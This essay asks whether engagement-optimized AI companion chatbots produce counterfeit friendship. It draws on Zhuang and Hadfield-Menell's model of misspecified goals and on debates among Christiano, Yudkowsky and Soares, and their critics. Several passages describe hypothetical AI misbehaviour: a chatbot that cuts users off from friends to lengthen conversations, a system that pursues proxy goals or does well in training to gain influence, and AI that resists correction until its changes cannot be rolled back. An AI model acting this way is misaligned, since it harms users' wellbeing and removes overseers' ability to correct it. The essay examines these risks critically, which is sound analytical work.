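The philosopher John Danaher would reject the assumption that a chatbot's friendship must be fake. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argues that robots can plausibly be friends, even of Aristotle's highest kind. Even if that argument fails, he thinks robots can fill other roles in a person's life and support her friendships with people. *It’s Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* defends the more modest view that people can already have some degree of friendship with social robots.

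Nobody can look inside a friend's mind to check that the friend cares about them. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, Danaher says we rely on "certain consistent performances", such as remembering what worries us and turning up when we need help. If that is enough evidence for a human friend, he thinks it would be arbitrary to demand more from a robot that behaves the same way.

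The argument is a good reply to anyone who is certain that a machine could never care. But a friend's behaviour is good evidence of care only because people who don't care usually behave differently. Someone who drives across town with dinner probably cares, because few people would take that trouble for someone they don't like. A chatbot trained to produce whatever sounds caring to users will sound caring whether or not it has any goodwill. This is Goodhart's law applied to the signs of friendship. The chatbot may still have goodwill, but its warm words are no longer much evidence of it.

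Even though Danaher's standard looks only at behaviour, it also rules out some chatbots. A good friend sometimes tells people that they owe someone an apology, and lets them go when they say goodbye. A chatbot that always takes the user's side doesn't behave this way. One that gave honest advice and encouraged a lonely user to phone her brother would do much better by this standard, though fewer users might return to it each day.

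This may not matter much to a hedonist or a very lonely person. If a man has nobody to talk to on most evenings and a chatbot cheers him up, it hasn't replaced a friend, and he may reasonably prefer it to silence. It would become a counterfeit friend if he turned down an invitation because the chatbot was easier company.

### Where chatbots differ from the older products

A follower count gives the user a number to pursue, but a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't, so Nguyen's value capture explains little here. The companies track the score instead, as in Yudkowsky's account of superstimuli. For that account to apply, chatbots would also have to trigger some social response more strongly than friends do. So far, De Freitas and colleagues have found only that a chatbot relieves loneliness about as well as a stranger does, and the warmest version of the chatbot in Kirk's study put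 people off.

Streamers can answer only a few of their viewers, which makes their attention valuable. A chatbot can answer everyone immediately, so its maker can't charge people for being noticed in a crowd. But a viewer ignored by a streamer may eventually give up and call a friend, and chatbot users never have that reason to stop.

Leaving a chatbot should be easier than leaving social media, because someone who stops using a chatbot loses no human friends. A student who gives up TikTok by herself misses what her classmates post there. But a chatbot company can also end the relationship without asking the user. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether on 13 February. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day, or 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's daily users. Many of them protested, partly because they found its replacement cold.

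## Would a more capable optimizer widen the gap or close it?

OpenAI withdrew its most flattering chatbot within days and retired an older one when it chose to. The more worrying forecasts concern systems that can do much more than write replies and may be harder for their makers to correct. These forecasts contain two different predictions.

In one scenario, people ask a powerful system to supply friendship and play, but its makers can only give it goals they know how to measure, so it supplies counterfeits. In another, a system trained to raise engagement comes to pursue stand-ins of its own. For example, it might keep seeking cheerful replies even after they had stopped coming from cheerful people.

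Flattering chatbots support the prediction about supplying counterfeits. They are much weaker evidence about what goals a system would develop, because a chatbot that seeks approval after its makers rewarded approval is doing exactly what they trained it to do.

### When a goal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of the first prediction. A robot acts for a person who cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's goal covers only some of them. Every attribute uses up a limited resource, such as time or attention. Once that resource is fully used, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

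"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's interactions, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but measures only the first two. As the system optimizes those two, the total value of all four rises, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens whichever two the designer measures.

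We can apply the model to two friends who value both the messages they send and how well they know each other. Suppose messages² + knowledge² can't exceed 100, in arbitrary units, and a program counts only messages.

| Messages | Mutual knowledge | Value if we add them | Value if we multiply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 48 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.1 | 50 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 | 26.9 |
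| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At first the program helps the friends. When they send 2 units of messages, one more reduces their knowledge of each other by only about 0.3 units. At 9.6 units, they would lose knowledge at a rate of about 3.4 units per extra unit of messages, but the program keeps increasing messages because it doesn't count knowledge. If we add the two goods, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do in their example, the friends end up slightly worse off than they began. But when we add, enough messages can make up for knowing nothing about each other. If friendship needs both, multiplying is more realistic, and the friends end up with nothing.

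Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes eventually settle, every attribute missing from its goal will end up at the lowest possible level. This result best fits the charge of counterfeiting, since the product would keep whatever its makers measured and lose the rest.

They also prove that this eventually pushes the person's welfare below any level we name, whichever attributes the designers measured and whatever method the robot uses, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if each further unit of a good is worth less and takes more resources to produce than the one before. Second, at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall very low.

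### When the theorem doesn't apply

The result fails if the trade-off between the two goods never gets worse. If each added unit of messages always reduced knowledge by exactly one unit, the total would stay the same however far the program went. Two people also can't know less than nothing about each other, so the added total in the table never falls below 10. Trust can fall further, because people can come to fear or hate each other. For friendship, then, the model gives better reason to expect hollowness than catastrophe.

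The model also assumes that messages and knowledge compete, but friends often learn about each other by writing. The research linking instant messaging to closer friendships suggests that many people are still on the part of the curve where more messages help.

Without a shared limit, stronger optimization can be good for users even when the measure is flawed. Suppose engagement with an app is the sum of how much it benefits people and how hard it is to put down. Suppose also that these two qualities vary independently, following bell curves of the same width. If a company tests 10 versions and keeps the most engaging, that version will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations better for users than a typical one. If it tests 1,000, the most engaging will be about 2.3 standard deviations better. That version will also be harder to put down by the same amount, so going from 10 versions to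 1,000 roughly doubles the gap between engagement and benefit, even though users are better off.

So it matters a lot whether the measured good uses up something the unmeasured good needs. Aristotle thought friends had to spend their days together, and people have little time to spare, so friendship is probably closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A game played for ten minutes on a train may be closer to the more optimistic model.

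### Changing the goal in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The designers could stop the robot from affecting anything its goal doesn't mention, but this is hard when nobody can list everything that matters. Or they could keep changing the goal so it always covers whatever people would benefit most from having more of. In the table, that means rewarding messages up to about 7 and then rewarding something that reflects mutual knowledge. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among works that discuss the blunter approach of limiting how hard a system optimizes.

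Updating the goal works in the model because people can see the whole state of the world at regular intervals. The robot also has to change things slowly enough for them to react, and not interfere when they change its goal. Greater capability would make both of the robot's requirements harder to meet.

Suppose it takes six months to notice that messages have passed their best level of 7.07. If messages were rising by one unit a year, they would have reached 7.57, and the sum of messages and mutual knowledge would still be 14.1. If a faster system were adding half a unit a month, messages would have reached 10 and mutual knowledge would have fallen to zero. A six-month delay is plausible because friendships change slowly and companies rarely measure them.

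### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2019) similarly expects machine learning to widen the gap, across a whole society, between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because it makes trial and error much more powerful. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. But they can't use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because they have no quick way to check whether they succeeded.

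One of his pairs of goals is improving someone's reported life satisfaction and actually helping that person live a good life. The difference is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix social media by replacing clicks with surveys. Surveys are a better measure than clicks as long as nobody is trying to influence the answers, but a system with enough influence over people could raise their scores by persuading them that an audience is as good as a friend.

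Christiano thinks people will manage for a while by noticing problems, improving their measures and banning the worst abuses, much as Facebook did when it adjusted its formula. He fears the world will eventually become too complicated for people to do this unaided, and that they will hand the job of fixing the measures to systems that also pursue measurable goals. People would be getting richer, and informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

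Christiano's essay is a forecast, not a study, and he applies it to companies, investors, police and lawmakers rather than to friendship. Its weakest step is the claim that people will fall behind. They might keep up if the same progress gives them tools for understanding complicated systems. His argument holds only if trial and error improves faster than those tools.

### The story of Mink

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predict what a system would want. They describe a fictional company, Galvanic, that trains a chatbot called Mink to keep its users talking.

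In the simplest version of the story, which the book treats as a fairy tale, Mink ends up pursuing exactly what Galvanic rewarded. That is harmless while Mink can only write replies. But its goal doesn't require users to sleep, have friends or be free to leave. A much more powerful Mink could get longer conversations, for example by making sure its users had nobody else to talk to.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect training to work even that neatly. They compare it to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and so produced people who love ice cream. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which they imagine training that happens to give an AI an attraction to cheerful responses. Once the AI was clever enough to invent new options, they write, it would find "other interactions it liked even more than cheerful user responses". If some string of text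 set off the same attraction more strongly, that text would be a superstimulus, like Yudkowsky's chocolate bar, and the AI might not need people for these interactions at all.

### Whether training gives a system one goal

One objection is that nobody trains a chatbot the way Galvanic trained Mink. Companies show a model a vast number of examples and then reward it for several things. OpenAI, for instance, rewarded ChatGPT for correctness and safety as well as approval. A system trained this way may never acquire one goal that overrides all others.

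*Book Review If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restates the reply that training does produce a bundle of drives rather than one goal, and that during training these drives combine to produce the behaviour the company wanted. In new circumstances, one of the drives may no longer lead to that behaviour, and the system will follow it anyway. The review adds that even a system with exactly the specified goal would almost always end badly if it were capable enough, so having a bundle of drives makes things worse.

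This reply shows only that mixed drives aren't guaranteed to be safe. People have mixed drives too, and these often keep each other in check. A woman scrolling at midnight may put her phone down because she is tired or has promised to call her sister in the morning. A chatbot with a drive to please people might also have a drive to be honest with them. Whether one drive would come to dominate as the chatbot became more capable is an empirical question.

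Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution could shape human motives only through genes, which hold far less information than a brain. Gradient descent, the method used to train an AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think this is closer to how a person learns. Someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for". They have a stake in the answer, since the essay appeared on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, and they say their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

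Their comparison with upbringing is persuasive for people who stay in the world they grew up in, but Nguyen's examples suggest that values can change when the world does. The travellers who cancelled dinners to reach their step targets had presumably enjoyed dinner with friends long before they owned a Fitbit. This is one anecdote about a step count, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about this kind of change, in which a mind encounters a new option and takes it.

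Barnett and colleagues also complain that the chapter spends more than 1,400 words on Mink and offers almost no research on whether today's training produces alien motives. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list real incidents, including ChatGPT's flattery of users. But people often flatter each other, so Barnett and colleagues think this points to human drives rather than alien ones. Collier's *More Was Possible* gives an even more ordinary explanation, that flattery increases engagement and engagement makes money. If she is right, the episode bears on the prediction about supplying counterfeits and is little evidence about ChatGPT's motives.

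Good behaviour isn't decisive either. Christiano points out that a system with an unrelated long-term aim could do well in training because doing well helps it gain influence, though he doesn't know how often this would happen. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They are right about the coworker, but partly because we know much more about why people bake than about why a trained network does what it does.

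### Could a capable system serve the real good?

Optimists think greater capability could help close the gap. Facebook's formula rewarded insults as much as congratulations, partly because software in 2018 was poor at telling them apart. Researchers have since used language models to identify posts that express care for others, or that people in both parties would value. A more capable system could also learn that a user who argues online until midnight usually regrets it and would have preferred to phone her brother. Nguyen doubts that anyone can count such things at scale, but if a program can read a conversation and judge whether it helped two people understand each other better, a measure no longer has to be as simple as a like.

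Even critics accept that relationships with AI companions might substantially benefit people (Knox, Ong and colleagues, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, 2025).

People can also correct an AI system while they are building it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. AI companies can do all of this, and they also have to sell useful products and obey the law. Barnett and colleagues add that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Kraus thinks the best reason for hope may be that people can use AI systems to work on the problem.

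The main reply is that understanding a good is different from being trained to pursue it. A con artist may understand friendship better than most of his victims. If a company rewards its chatbot for bringing users back every day, a better understanding of friendship gives the chatbot better ways to do that. It could work out which evenings a user would otherwise spend with friends, and send her something interesting just before she leaves the house. A chatbot with a different goal could use the same knowledge to remind her to go. A more capable chatbot could do either, depending on what the company rewards.

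Many observers doubt that companies will choose well. In *AI Companion Piece*, the blogger Zvi expects the version that maximizes engagement and profit to attract the most money and win by default, though he leaves open whether users' preference for a better version could overcome this. According to the forum post *abramdemski's Shortform*, companies may keep improving at preventing the delusions that chatbots have encouraged in some users, or they may continue to train too simply on thumbs-up ratings and fix problems only to avoid a public backlash.

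Yudkowsky and Soares are also sceptical about using AI to help. According to Kraus, they agree that it could make systems easier to inspect, but reply that people may find a problem and still not know how to fix it. Facebook's problem was a lack of will. Its staff saw that the formula spread false posts, but the company wouldn't accept a fix that reduced engagement too much. More capable tools might solve the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe without making a company like Facebook more willing to accept such a fix.

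### Does hollowness rise with optimizing power?

The critics' forecast depends on the claim that stronger optimization produces hollower products. If that is true, we might expect the more heavily optimized products that already exist to be hollower than the rest.

| Product | How people tuned it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Cow Clicker* | One designer built it by hand in three days | It offered almost no challenge, but some players made friends |
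| Gamified apps such as Duolingo | Typically with A/B tests | Some users chased points instead of learning; nobody knows how many |
| Facebook's ranked feed | A program predicted each user's responses | People who left for six weeks felt better by 0.06 standard deviations |
| Chatbots | Training on ratings and other signals, then A/B tests | Flattery made people less willing to apologize; a month with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on their health |

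The cases in this table don't get steadily hollower from top to bottom. One man made the emptiest game as a joke. In the earlier cases, the clearest counterfeit friendships came from OnlyFans agencies, which hired people to impersonate someone else and needed little more than sales figures and a manual. Chatbots can adapt every word to the user, yet the evidence that they displace friends is still weak.

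The table doesn't refute the pattern either. It compares games with friendships, and there is no common scale for how hollow each one is. "Optimizing power" also has several meanings, including how much data a company has, how many versions it can try and how much of the product it can change. Facebook's ranking program was powerful, but its staff chose the weights in a hurry. The newest products have also had the least time to show slow effects.

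Other differences between the products could hide a real pattern or create a false one. For example, a company that profits from longer sessions has a reason both to invest in stronger optimization and to sell something hollow, so the two would go together even if optimization did no harm. Comparing companion apps with general assistants could help separate the effects of business model and capability. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) distinguishes apps designed for friendship or romance from general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people also use for emotional support. If a companion app and a general assistant ran on equally capable models, a difference between them would be better evidence about the effects of business and design than about those of capability.

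Users also choose their products. Lonely people may be more likely to download a companion app, and bored commuters a tile-matching game. If the most carefully tuned products attract people who already lack friends, those products will look worse than they are.

Critics also tend to pick bad products as examples. Few people write about a spelling game that a company tested for years and that children enjoy. The worst tuned products are also easier to find than the worst untuned ones, because tuned products have more users and so get more press. Suppose 50 products are heavily tuned and 50 are not, and 10 in each group are hollow. Journalists might write about eight of the hollow tuned products and only one of the hollow untuned ones. A reader would conclude that tuning causes hollowness, although the rate is 20 per cent in both groups.

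A better test would vary only the amount of optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* cites work by Gao and colleagues on what happens to stand-in measures as they are optimized harder. Researchers could run a similar test for friendship by training one chatbot on the same user ratings for a short, medium or long time and assigning the versions to people at random. Six months later, they would ask both the users and their friends how often they met. If people with the most heavily trained version saw their friends least, the critics' forecast would look much stronger. If the medium version did best, the results would resemble the table of messages and knowledge. If people saw their friends more with each increase in training, the results would favour the optimists.

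### Products that people can quit

All the existing evidence comes from products people can stop using. When a seller makes an app too hollow or demanding, some users leave, which gives the seller a reason to change it. Leaving is harder when a person's friends are all on the same network, but even then nobody forces her to open the app.

This makes it difficult to use today's modest harms to predict what a much more capable system would do. The harms may be modest because optimizing for engagement isn't very damaging, or because users and regulators intervene before it goes further. If abramdemski's more pessimistic path is right, companies take about as much risk as they can without causing a backlash, so the harm we observe mostly measures what the public will put up with. That harm would grow if people became worse at noticing it.

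In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, too, people are safe only while they can switch the robot off or change its goal. Christiano expects them to lose that ability gradually. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described a collective system much more powerful than humans, in which nearly every actor, human or not, would oppose undoing the changes. Eventually, he said, "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes". Yudkowsky and Soares expect a more abrupt change. They argue that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must work the first time on a system that could.

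Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a clean break, and Barnett and colleagues point out that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If AI systems spend years at that stage, people will see them resist correction in small ways before they can do so in large ones. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review that agrees with much of the book, also predicts many chances to reduce the risk along the way.

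But people would have to recognize those chances, and a good counterfeit is hard to notice. Users complain the same day when a chatbot insults them, but they may see nothing to complain about if it slowly replaces their friends while keeping them in a good mood. The company will see only that they keep coming back.
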